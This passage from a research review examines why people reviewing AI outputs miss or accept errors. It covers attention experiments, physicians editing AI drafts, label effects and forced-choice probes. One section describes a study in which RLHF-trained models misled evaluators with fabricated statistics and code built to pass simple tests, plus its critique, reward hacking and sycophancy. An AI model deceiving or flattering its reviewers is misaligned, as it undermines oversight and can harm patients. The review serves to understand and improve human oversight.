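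An experiment by Neisser and Becklen in 1975, which Simons and Chabris summarise, gives a more lifelike example. Participants watched two overlaid films, one of a ball game and one of a hand-slapping game, and had to follow one of them. At one point a player threw the ball out of the game, and for 20 seconds the players pretended to pass it. None of the 24 participants mentioned that the ball had gone. In other trials, three people mentioned a ball that appeared in the hand game, three mentioned that women had replaced the men in the ball game, and one mentioned that the hand players had stopped to shake hands. With numbers this small, the difference between none and three could easily be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

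Neither experiment involved reading. Unlike someone watching a film, a reader can check for omissions by asking what a letter about paracetamol ought to contain and then looking for it. Whether she does so depends on her knowledge and on what she thinks her task is. A reviewer told to correct mistakes in the draft has less reason to ask that question than one told to make sure the patient will be safe.

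### False statements that readers pass over

The experiments described so far used visual material, but a fault in a text is a fault of meaning. The nearest evidence on such faults is the "Moses illusion", which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark. People rarely made this mistake when the question named Nixon instead. People evidently miss a wrong name more easily if it belongs to roughly the right kind of person, which suggests that readers often check only whether a word fits the general sense of a sentence.

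This is closer to output review than the gorilla is. The error is a single word in plain text, and the reader already has the knowledge needed to catch it. The task also directs the reader's attention elsewhere, because the question is about the number of animals and takes for granted who put them on the ark. A language model's mistakes may often be of this kind, since a model tends to write words that are plausible in context. If the clinic's draft had once said "ibuprofen" instead of "paracetamol", a reviewer checking the number of tablets might well have missed it.

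The comparison is imperfect because people who answer quiz questions normally assume the questions are sensible, whereas a reviewer knows the text may be wrong. Knowing this should make her more careful, but she still won't know which word to doubt.

### Watching reviewers' eyes

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. It distinguishes fixations, when the eye rests on one place, from saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Researchers have begun using eye trackers on people who review AI outputs, or text they believe an AI produced.

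In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software professionals from 20 organisations to review four short code files, with up to ten minutes for each. In two of the files, labels marked certain passages as written by a language model and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them, but people had written all of the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one. Any difference in how they read the passage was therefore due to what they believed about its origin.

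Participants looked longer at labelled code. On one six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made little difference on very short passages. Saccade length did not change. Khojah and colleagues take short saccades as a sign of close, line-by-line inspection, so they conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly.

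That conclusion depends on a debatable measure. A reviewer who reads every line twice makes jumps of about the same length as one who reads every line once, but most people would call the double reading more thorough. The extra time may have been wasted, or it may have gone into the care that the participants said they were taking.

In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 32 participants (37.5%) said they had judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager said they expected more logical errors from people and more quality problems from AI. If these accounts are accurate, two reviewers with the same instructions can look for different problems, and each is more likely to miss the ones the other is looking for.

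Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the reviews realistic, but they did not score who found them, so we don't know whether the reviewers missed more. The study shows only that a label changes how long people look and that some people say it changes what they look for.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people as they judged chatbot replies. Each participant read a prompt and two replies, rated both and chose the better one, much like the work developers pay for when they collect preferences to train a model. The researchers found distinct reading patterns for preferred and rejected replies. But the participants weren't looking for faults, and the study had no list of faults to compare their choices with, so a different pattern could mean that the reader had noticed an error or that the reply was dull, confusing or badly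 organised.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also leave some doubt about who wrote these replies. They say a language model generated them, but they describe the collection the replies came from as human-generated. People wrote the code in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, so neither study is clear evidence of how people read text written by a model. That might matter, because fluent model text could be easier to skim than writing or code by people.

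Gaze data are most useful for showing what a reviewer didn't notice. If her eyes never came near the dose, she almost certainly didn't notice that it was wrong. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* calls this a search error and separates it from later failures to recognise or judge what one has seen. But looking at something doesn't mean noticing it, as the radiologists who looked at the gorilla show. A longer look doesn't necessarily help either. In another of Berbaum's studies, which Hollingworth and colleagues also review, radiologists' eyes rested just as long on an abnormality whether or not the image also contained a more obvious one.

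An eye tracker also doesn't show what a person is looking for. Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern that separated participants who had changed their criteria from those who hadn't. A reviewer can't look at a missing warning, but gaze can still offer a clue. Some participants in the code study repeatedly looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether they matched. A reviewer who never looked at the patient's message could not have connected the flu powder with the tablets, but one who looked back and forth between the message and the draft reply would at least have had the chance.

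### Can't the reviewer just read it again?

The obvious objection to applying these findings to text is that text stays on the screen, whereas the gorilla is visible for only five seconds. A reviewer can reread a sentence, compare it with another or return to it later, so failures that depend on a brief glimpse should largely disappear.

The objection is a strong one against the basketball videos, but several of the other effects occurred with material that stayed in view. The radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers could look at each mammogram for as long as their work allowed. Evans and colleagues add that in laboratory searches too, people miss targets more often when targets are rare, even if the display stays up until they dismiss it. Readers can still see the question about Moses while they answer it. In these cases people could have looked again, but either they didn't or it didn't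 help.

The results from the forest pictures suggest that people miss things partly because they stop looking too soon. Participants could search each picture for as long as they chose, within a time limit for the whole session, and those who kept looking longer after finding the first face missed the second one less often. Spending more time on the text may therefore reduce this kind of miss, but a reviewer who has just found a fault, or who has found none in the last forty letters, may see little reason to keep looking.

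What a reader notices on rereading also depends on what she is trying to do. Simons and Chabris report that everyone who watched Neisser's early films without having to count anything noticed the woman with the umbrella. In one version, only 6 of 28 people who had to follow the passes noticed her, but 48% did after two rounds of practice, when the task presumably took less of their attention. So a reviewer who has checked the doses may well see the flattery if she rereads the letter with nothing particular to check, but she may overlook it again if she is rechecking the doses.

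## Why reviewers accept faulty outputs they have read

A reviewer can read the wrong dose in the clinic's letter and still send the letter because she believes the dose is right or assumes it came from a reliable source. Her mistake is in judging the dose, so reading the letter more attentively would not have helped.

Few experiments cleanly separate accepting a fault from failing to notice it, because most record only whether people corrected or approved a faulty text. But in several experiments people clearly worked on the text before approving it, and in one the fault was so obvious that they can hardly have missed it.

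### Doctors and draft replies to patients

The study closest to the clinic's letter is by Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One had a typo in a drug name, another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's illness to a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

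Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. These included seven to nine physicians (35% to 45% of the 20) who sent the faulty draft without any edits, so another four to eight must have edited it without properly fixing the error. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of the errors.

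The four errors probably got through for different reasons. A misspelt drug name is easy to read past, like Moses on the ark. A physician who doesn't know that the vaccination advice has changed can read the old advice carefully and still agree with it. The reply about the child is the most worrying, because the signs were textbook and only five physicians flagged the omission. Biro and colleagues suggest that a plausible diagnosis in the draft may have kept physicians from thinking of another. A stomach bug is a reasonable first guess, and nothing in the reply looks wrong to a reader who has made the same guess.

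The results also suggest automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. But all 18 drafts came from an AI, so the results don't show whether the physicians would have been more careful with a colleague's draft. They also don't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

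In real clinics, physicians can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other pilots almost always had to edit a draft before sending it. We therefore can't conclude that two thirds of all AI errors reach patients. But if clinicians discard the drafts that look bad, the errors in the drafts they keep will mostly be plausible ones.

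### A label that says an AI did the work

Researchers can test whether people defer to AI in particular by showing everyone the same work and varying only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

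When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who saw the human label missed the right mark by 1.39 points on average, and those who saw the AI label missed it by 1.59 points, which is 14% more. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, region and background, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. When the suggested mark was too generous, the average error was 1.94 points under the human label and 1.82 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

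The label seems to have made less difference than the suggested mark itself. Counting the correct answers was enough to show that the mark was 3 points off, yet both groups left much of that error in place. Goulas and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which people start from a given number and don't move far enough away from it. Some of the gap may also reflect the teachers' values. Several said in their closing comments that a fair mark depends on a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, so a teacher who gives a struggling pupil 4 instead of 2 hasn't necessarily missed anything.

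An average also doesn't show how many teachers deferred to the AI. A difference of 0.3 points could mean that most teachers corrected the AI's mark slightly less than they would have corrected a colleague's, or that one in ten left the whole 3-point error in place but would have corrected a colleague's mark in full.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers defer to an AI only when it is strict because strictness makes a grader look competent. In their statistical analysis, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This explanation is shaky because the teachers gave the ratings after they had decided on a mark, so they may have been justifying the decision. It also fits poorly with the study's finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader even when the mark was harsh, though the gap was smaller than for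 generous marks.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of the groups being compared overlap, and the researchers advise caution, so the results don't establish that the people most at home with AI are also the most deferential to it. On average, the teachers were somewhat unwilling to let AI do the grading (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5). Evidently people can be reluctant to hand a task to an AI and still correct its mistakes too little.

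Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, a dissertation at the University of Central Florida, found no such effect with a different task. Readers looked for inconsistencies in explanatory passages that she attributed to a person, an AI or no author. The inconsistencies were either internal or external, which in this line of research usually means that the passage contradicts itself or contradicts what the reader already knows. The stated author made no significant difference to hit rate, sensitivity or reporting threshold. In an exploratory analysis, reading comprehension and working memory did predict who detected the errors.

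The two results are compatible because the tasks were difficult in different ways. Goulas and colleagues told the teachers which answers were correct, so the teachers mainly had to decide whether to overrule another grader. The grader's identity is relevant to that decision because there might have been a reason for the mark a colleague or a machine gave. Flores Cruz's readers had to find the fault themselves, and whether a passage contradicts itself doesn't depend on who wrote it.

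A less interesting explanation is that the label has a small effect, which a non-significant result doesn't rule out. The effect on harsh marks was small, and Goulas and colleagues had 677 teachers in that half of the experiment. Another possibility is that a label makes some readers more suspicious of a text while others relax. The software professionals in Khojah and colleagues' study looked longer at code with an AI label.

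A reviewer of the clinic's letter has to find the wrong dose without a list that points to it, and then decide whether to trust her own knowledge over the draft. The experiments suggest that knowing an AI wrote the letter will matter mostly in the second step, when she already has a doubt.

### Wording that sounds right

A reviewer who can't easily check a claim may judge it by how it reads. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Plausibility as Failure* by having three academic researchers evaluate four chatbots' replies over three rounds. In the first round, the evaluators scored each reply from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, relevance and depth. In the second, they answered simpler questions about how satisfactory the replies were. The third round used prompts designed to mislead the chatbots, some about events and documents that don't exist. The evaluators only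 had to say whether there was a problem and describe it. Two analysts judged the same replies and then reviewed the evaluators' scores and comments.

The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. One prompt asked for a cherry blossom trip to Japan for a traveller who could only go in mid-May. The chatbot LeChat recommended three blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom is over by mid-May. The analysts found that evaluators rarely reported such irrelevant material and often regarded extra detail as a bonus.

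The evaluators also mixed up the criteria. Their explanations of correctness scores were sometimes about depth or consistency, so a long, orderly reply could earn a good score for correctness without anyone checking whether it was correct. Agreement was poor even on simple matters. For example, a reply about a journey lacked an actual timetable. One evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance for that reason, another made much the same complaint but gave it the middle score, and the third gave it the highest score without comment.

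Some of the faults the evaluators let pass are debatable. When asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter, Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed other things UNESCO had done in the field. The analysts called the list misleading speculation, but none of the evaluators objected, and many readers would probably have found it useful. Another Gemini reply, to a prospective Brazilian immigrant, stated that some negative stereotypes about immigrants can exist in Portugal and cited only a blog post. The analysts saw this as a sign of bias, while the evaluators scored the reply favourably. The source is weak, but the claim is so mild that the analysts and evaluators may simply have had different standards.

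The study can't show that fluency caused the misses, because it had three evaluators and didn't vary the wording in a controlled way. Long replies with many references may also be better on average, which would make length a reasonable but unreliable guide to quality. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Oliveira and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. In their research, people trusted a model's answers more when it used phrases such as "I am sure" and when the answers were longer, even if the longer answers were less accurate. Trusting an answer is different from missing a fault in it, but if length raises trust without raising accuracy, readers will probably accept more wrong answers when those answers are long.

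### Replies trained to win approval

Training can make this problem worse even when developers do not intend it to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for replies that people approve. If people sometimes approve a wrong answer because it is convincing, RLHF rewards the model for convincing wrong answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs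 from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for what this report calls a miss, a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts as right. They trained one version of the reading model on judgements of answers to this kind of question and another on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task and training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgements mistaken, before | All judgements mistaken, after |
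|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The increases in the paper's abstract, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong answers 50% to 62% more often after the training. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs overall, although the models had become barely more accurate. Evaluators judged the first reading model's outputs less accurately than chance.

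The evaluators worked at least as hard after the training as before, but the outputs had become harder to fault. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after the training and wrote slightly more tests. Before the training, the reading model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and one of its arguments supported one answer at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one example it fabricated economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

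The programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators often looked first for common slips, such as code that reads beyond the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. It also wrote more tangled code, which led evaluators to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

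Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself.

Other researchers doubt that the experiment represents ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their evidence is not comprehensive.

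The programming experiment has an obvious weakness even without any bugs, because nobody judged the programs during training. There were too few human judgements to learn from, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. It was a reasonable imitation of the evaluators, agreeing with their judgements almost as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63). But the model was rewarded directly for passing simple tests, so we would expect it to learn to pass them.

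The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it does much less to weaken the finding about reviewers, which matters more for understanding what people miss. Whatever went wrong in the training, it produced wrong answers that people with relevant experience accepted more often, even though they tried just as hard to catch them.

Wen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed replies that were assertive, long or sycophantic (telling people what they wanted to hear). A model that learns from approval could pick up any of these habits, as OpenAI found with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The flattery in the clinic's draft might likewise lead a reviewer to rate the letter higher.

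### Too little time to check

A time limit can affect what a reviewer relies on, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Evaluators had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 English words. Reading a whole passage in that time would mean reading 1,250 words a minute, about five times the normal speed, with no time left for the question or the model's argument. Evaluators had to search for relevant lines or rely on the argument. The people who originally decided the right answers had no time limit.

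Everyone in that experiment had the same three-minute limit, so the results don't show how many of the misses the limit caused. More time might have done little to help evaluators catch the invented statistics if they saw no reason to look them up. But a made-up quotation is easy to expose only for someone who has read the passage.

In her second experiment, Flores Cruz varied reading speed directly by showing words at 100, 300 or 600 a minute. Readers again looked for inconsistencies, and those at the slowest speed caught significantly more than those at the fastest. The slowest group had a lower threshold for reporting an inconsistency, but their sensitivity was no different.

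That is unexpected, because most people would assume that rushing makes text harder to understand. Perhaps rushed readers aren't sure they read a sentence correctly, so when something seems odd they blame themselves and accept the text. If reviewers behave the same way, a clinic that gives its staff more time per letter should expect them to report more of the real faults, but also to complain more about sound letters. The comparison is loose, though, because the experimenter set the pace in Flores Cruz's study, whereas a reviewer can usually slow down for a difficult sentence.

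The evidence on workload is weaker than the evidence on time limits for a single text. Biro and colleagues suggest that burnout and mental fatigue contributed to the physicians' misses, but this remains a guess because all the physicians had the same 18 messages. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. They also found the first two rounds so demanding that they cut the number of prompts from ten to seven, then to six. Because they changed the prompts themselves and the evaluation form at the same time, it is unclear which change affected the evaluators' judgement.

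AI drafts can add to the workload they are supposed to reduce. The system in New York drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response. Staff who read every draft would have spent much of their reviewing time on replies that nobody was going to send.

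## Noticed but not reported: what a yes/no question fails to record

A reviewer who leaves the flattery out of her report on the clinic's letter may still have noticed it. She may have been unsure whether it counted as a fault, or thought her job was only to check the doses. Experiments on inattentional blindness raise a similar doubt, because psychologists usually find out what people missed by asking them. If people often say they didn't notice something when they did, those experiments overestimate how much people overlook, and anyone who relies on reviewers' reports may also overestimate how much reviewers miss.

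*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2024) tested this in five online experiments with more than 25,000 participants. Each participant had only one critical trial, because someone who has answered questions about one unexpected object will expect another.

### A second question after "no"

In the first experiment, a cross appeared on the screen for a fifth of a second on each trial, and participants judged whether its horizontal or vertical arm was longer. On the fourth trial, a vertical red line appeared with the cross, near the left or right edge of the display. After judging the cross, participants answered the standard question of whether they had noticed anything unusual that wasn't there on earlier trials. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 (28.6%) said no.

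By the usual standard, those 107 were blind to the line. But the researchers then gave everyone a forced-choice probe. They said there had been a red line, asked which side it was on, and told people to guess if they didn't know. Of the 107, 68 (63.6%) chose the correct side, when guessing alone would give about 50%. Their sensitivity, d′, was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.85), so the effect may be small but is probably real.

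A forced choice removes the decision about whether to report. Someone with a faint impression of something on the left may well say no when asked if she noticed anything unusual, but she has no reason to ignore that impression when she has to pick a side.

More specific yes/no questions don't have this advantage. In Simons and Chabris's gorilla study, more pointed questions produced almost no further reports, which seemed to show that the other viewers had missed the gorilla. Nartker and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people don't like to take back an answer they have just given. A peer reviewer of their paper objected, in comments the journal published, that many well-known studies ask a series of follow-up questions, so the field doesn't rely on a single yes or no. The objection is fair, but many of those follow-ups are also yes/no questions, and someone reluctant to change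 their answer can say no to all of them.

### Reluctance to say yes

People who have seen something may still say no for several reasons. They may doubt their own eyes or wonder whether it was unusual enough to mention. They may fear being asked next to identify it, or worry that noticing it makes them look as though they neglected the task. A reviewer who notices flattery could have all of these worries, especially if her instructions mention only medical accuracy.

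To measure such reluctance, Nartker and colleagues showed no extra object to a quarter or a third of the participants in three of the experiments. These participants answered the same questions, and their answers provided a false-alarm rate. Experiment 2 repeated the task with the cross, using a red or blue line. In Experiments 4 and 5, participants watched black and white squares for about 17 seconds and counted how often those of one colour bounced off the walls of a rectangle. Meanwhile, a circle or triangle crossed the display and was visible for five seconds.

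| Experiment | Extra object | Denied noticing it | Correct choices among those who denied it | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 28.6% of 374 | Side 63.6% | Not measured |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% of 844 | Colour 58.5% | 0.31 |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 30.9% of 5,296 | Side 55.8% | Not measured |
| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% of 977 | Colour 65.4%, shape 54.1%, side 52.0% | 0.85 |
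| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29.0% of 8,069 | Colour 52.5%, shape 54.5%, side 50.6% | 0.45 |

All three thresholds are positive, which means people leaned towards saying no. In Experiment 5, 71% of those with an extra shape on their screen said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those without one. If people had been equally sensitive but had used a neutral threshold, about 84% of the first group and 16% of the second would have said yes.

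However, a positive c doesn't prove that anyone noticed the shape but said no. The same two percentages would arise if 69% of people had seen the shape clearly and the other 31% hadn't seen it at all, with 7% of that 31% saying yes by mistake. The case for unreported noticing therefore depends on the follow-up questions, and in Experiment 5 the people who had said no did only slightly better than chance on these. With 2,339 such people, the results for colour and shape were still statistically significant, but the result for side was not.

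The high score for colour in Experiment 4 is misleading. When the extra shape had the colour that participants were watching, 29% of them missed it, compared with 87% when it had the other colour. Someone who was counting white squares and noticed nothing new may reason that she would have noticed a white shape, so the extra shape must have been black. That guess is right more often than not, even if she saw nothing. Participants seem to have reasoned this way, because 80% of those shown no extra shape guessed the colour they hadn't been watching. Nartker and colleagues ran Experiment 5 with orange and green shapes to remove this clue, and sensitivity to colour fell from 0.82 to 0.12.

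### People who were sure they had seen nothing

In Experiment 3, participants also rated their confidence in their yes or no answer from 0 (not at all) to 3 (highly). Of the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, 115 (56.4%) chose the correct side (d′ = 0.34, confidence interval 0.08 to 0.60). This is better than guessing, which suggests that even some people who were sure they had noticed nothing had perceived something.

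This is the most surprising result in the paper and one of the least secure. The next most confident group, with 601 people, was right only 49.4% of the time. Together, the two groups scored 51.2%, barely better than chance. It would be odd if people who were certain they had seen nothing had taken in more than people who were fairly sure.

Another problem, raised by a peer reviewer, is that 18 of the 204 said they were highly confident both that they had noticed nothing and about which side it had been on, and 14 of those 18 were right about the side. The reviewer thinks they misread the scale or answered carelessly. Nartker and colleagues reply that the two answers are compatible, because a person can be sure that nothing was there and still be sure that, if anything was, it was on the left. They add that people who misread the scale should also have done so after a "yes", yet only 28 of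 the 2,677 people who gave a highly confident yes gave the lowest rating to their choice of side.

The reviewer proposed removing the 14 who were right, but that would push the result towards chance. If all 18 are removed, 101 of the remaining 186 people (54.3%) were right, which guessing could easily produce. Whether people who confidently said "no" perceived anything therefore depends heavily on how one treats a few strange answers. The finding about less confident people is more robust, since those who were not at all confident in their "no" chose the correct side 65.6% of the time.

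### Correcting for lucky guesses

The same peer reviewer estimated how many people the yes/no question had misclassified. In Experiment 1, 107 people denied noticing the line, of whom 39 chose the wrong side and 68 the correct one. The 39 were presumably guessing, and since a guess between two options is right half the time, about 39 of the 68 must have guessed too. That leaves 29 people whose correct answers are not explained by guessing. If these 29 count as having noticed the line, the share who missed it falls from 28.6% to 20.9%.

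This correction for guessing makes less difference in Experiments 2, 3 and 5. The share who missed the object falls from 27.7% to 23.0% in Experiment 2 and from 30.9% to 27.3% in Experiment 3. In Experiment 5 it falls from 29.0% to between 26.4% and 28.7%, depending on the follow-up question. Experiment 4 is less clear because the share falls from 57.3% to 52.6% on the shape question and 55.1% on the side question, but to 39.7% on the colour question, where some people probably worked out the right answer without seeing the shape. On this calculation, most people who said they noticed nothing had taken in nothing that the probe could detect.

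Nartker and colleagues reject the calculation because it assumes that each person either saw the object or didn't. They prefer to think of people as having more or less information about it. For example, someone who has to say which of two displays contains a faint pattern could be right 70% of the time by seeing it clearly on 40% of trials and guessing on the rest, or by having a weak and unreliable impression every time.

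The experiments don't settle which of the two possibilities is closer to the truth, but the difference matters for reviewers' reports. If 29 of the 107 people saw the line clearly and didn't report it, a better question could add 29 good reports. But if all 107 had a faint impression of it, pressing them to report it would produce many wrong answers along with the right ones.

The answers also can't show which people saw the line. If the correction is right, about 39 of the 68 people who chose the correct side guessed it by luck, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 29. A wrong answer doesn't prove that someone saw nothing either, because they may have pressed the wrong button, forgotten, or noticed some other property of the line. Nartker and colleagues therefore treat all the answers as if they came from one "super subject", and their conclusions apply only to the group.

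### Whether a correct guess means that someone saw it

On the traditional view, people in these experiments don't consciously see the unexpected object, even if they are looking straight at it. Several theories of consciousness rely on this as evidence that awareness requires attention. The forced-choice results don't refute this view, because people might guess correctly without any conscious experience. A second peer reviewer compared the results with masked priming, in which a word or picture appears so briefly that people say they didn't see it, yet it influences their answers. The reviewer also asked whether anyone would say that the radiologists who failed to mention a gorilla in a chest scan had seen it, if some of them could have guessed which lung it was in.

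Nartker and colleagues think that a deliberate, correct answer about an object's colour or position is normally a sign of conscious perception. But they call this interpretation tentative, and their main claim is narrower. They claim that people as a group can report features of things they deny noticing. One of them, the philosopher Ian Phillips, has argued elsewhere that researchers should treat perception as conscious by default. Berger and Mylopoulos dispute this in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*. They had argued earlier that some objections to the evidence for unconscious perception are not decisive. Daniel Simons, who ran the gorilla study with Chabris, takes a middle position. He agrees in The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* that awareness is not all or nothing.

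People may also have seen the object consciously and then forgotten it. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, leaves open whether people fail to experience the object or fail to remember it. Forgetting can't fully explain the forced-choice results, since people retained some information long enough to use it, but it could explain why they retained so little.

A clinic needs to know whether a reviewer had enough information to act on, even if it can't settle what consciousness is. Knowing that a line was probably on the left doesn't show that someone could write "the first sentence flatters the patient", because the probes tested colour, shape and position, and flattery depends on meaning. Nartker and colleagues mention a 1999 study by Rees and colleagues in which the brains of people who didn't notice unexpected letters responded no differently to words than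 to meaningless strings. If people take in the look of unattended text but not its meaning, a reviewer who skips a sentence probably won't retain much that would help her judge it. None of the five experiments covers a reviewer who reads the sentence and says nothing.

### Side effects in drug trials

Medical researchers have more practical experience of people who know something and don't report it. In a drug trial, they can ask patients an open question about how they have been, or go through a list of symptoms. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found 33 studies of different ways of asking, most of which compared open questions with checklists. The diseases and drugs varied widely, but people generally reported more symptoms when the questions were more specific.

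*How experiences become data* compared a general question, a checklist and an in-depth interview in two trials of malaria and HIV drugs. The checklist brought out information that the general question hadn't, and the interviews brought out still more. Patients had forgotten some things and considered others too minor or irrelevant to mention, and some were afraid to report. A checklist can remind people of what they have forgotten, but it won't do much to help someone who fears the consequences of reporting.

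An open question can also require a judgment before the respondent can answer it. According to *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey covering 39 trials, 7 used only general questions, 10 used only structured ones and 12 used both. Some of the general questions asked how the patient had been feeling. Another asked parents whether their child had suffered any serious side effect from the drug. To answer that, a parent has to decide whether a symptom was serious and whether the drug caused it, so a child's headache may go unreported. A reviewer who is asked "Did you find any safety problems?" likewise has to decide whether the flattery she noticed is a safety problem before she can mention it.

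Researchers still use a mix of these methods. *Development and feasibility testing of the taVNS adverse events questionnaire* reviewed studies of a treatment that stimulates a nerve through the ear, and found that some used open questions and many more used symptom scales or questionnaires. The studies with structured questionnaires produced the most detailed and comparable data.

Some of the additional reports will be false alarms, but the share is hard to estimate because there is usually no independent record of who had a headache. Even a low error rate can add up on a long list. In Nartker and colleagues' fifth experiment, 7% of people said yes when no shape had appeared. If patients were wrong as often about each of 20 symptoms they hadn't had, they would report an average of 1.4 of them.

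A symptom can also be real without being a side effect. Suppose 10 of 100 patients on a drug and 5 of 100 on a placebo report headaches when asked an open question, while 30 and 25 report them when given a checklist. The checklist finds more headaches, but the drug accounts for 5 of them either way. In the two trials of malaria and HIV drugs, the additional information didn't change which events the staff attributed to the drugs. It can still be useful, because staff judge events one at a time, and a side effect may become apparent only when researchers combine the data from many patients.

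### A forced-choice test for AI review

No published study seems to have used forced-choice probes to find out what reviewers of AI outputs noticed but left out of their reports. Such a study would not be difficult to run. Suppose 100 reviewers check the clinic's letter and 40 of them report the flattery. The researchers then take the letter away and ask the other 60 whether it began by praising the patient's judgement or by expressing sympathy for her headache. Forty-five correctly choose praise.

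The 15 who chose sympathy were presumably guessing, so about 15 of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses too. That leaves 30 people, out of the 60, who had noticed the praise. Counting only the reports would give 40 reviewers who noticed it, when the real figure is nearer 70. With only 60 people answering the probe, chance alone could put that total between about 55 and 81.

The correction also assumes that guessers are equally likely to choose either answer, but reviewers who know that chatbots tend to flatter may choose praise without remembering the sentence. The participants who worked out that the shape must have been black did something similar. To check for this, the researchers could give another group a letter with neither opening and ask the same question. If 60% of that group chose praise, only about 22 of the 60 reviewers would have taken in the sentence, and the total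 would fall to about 62.

Even then, the probe would not show why those reviewers did not report the flattery. The researchers would also have to ask something like whether the opening sentence should stay in the letter. The answer would be only a rough guide, because a reviewer may form an opinion of the sentence only when asked about it.

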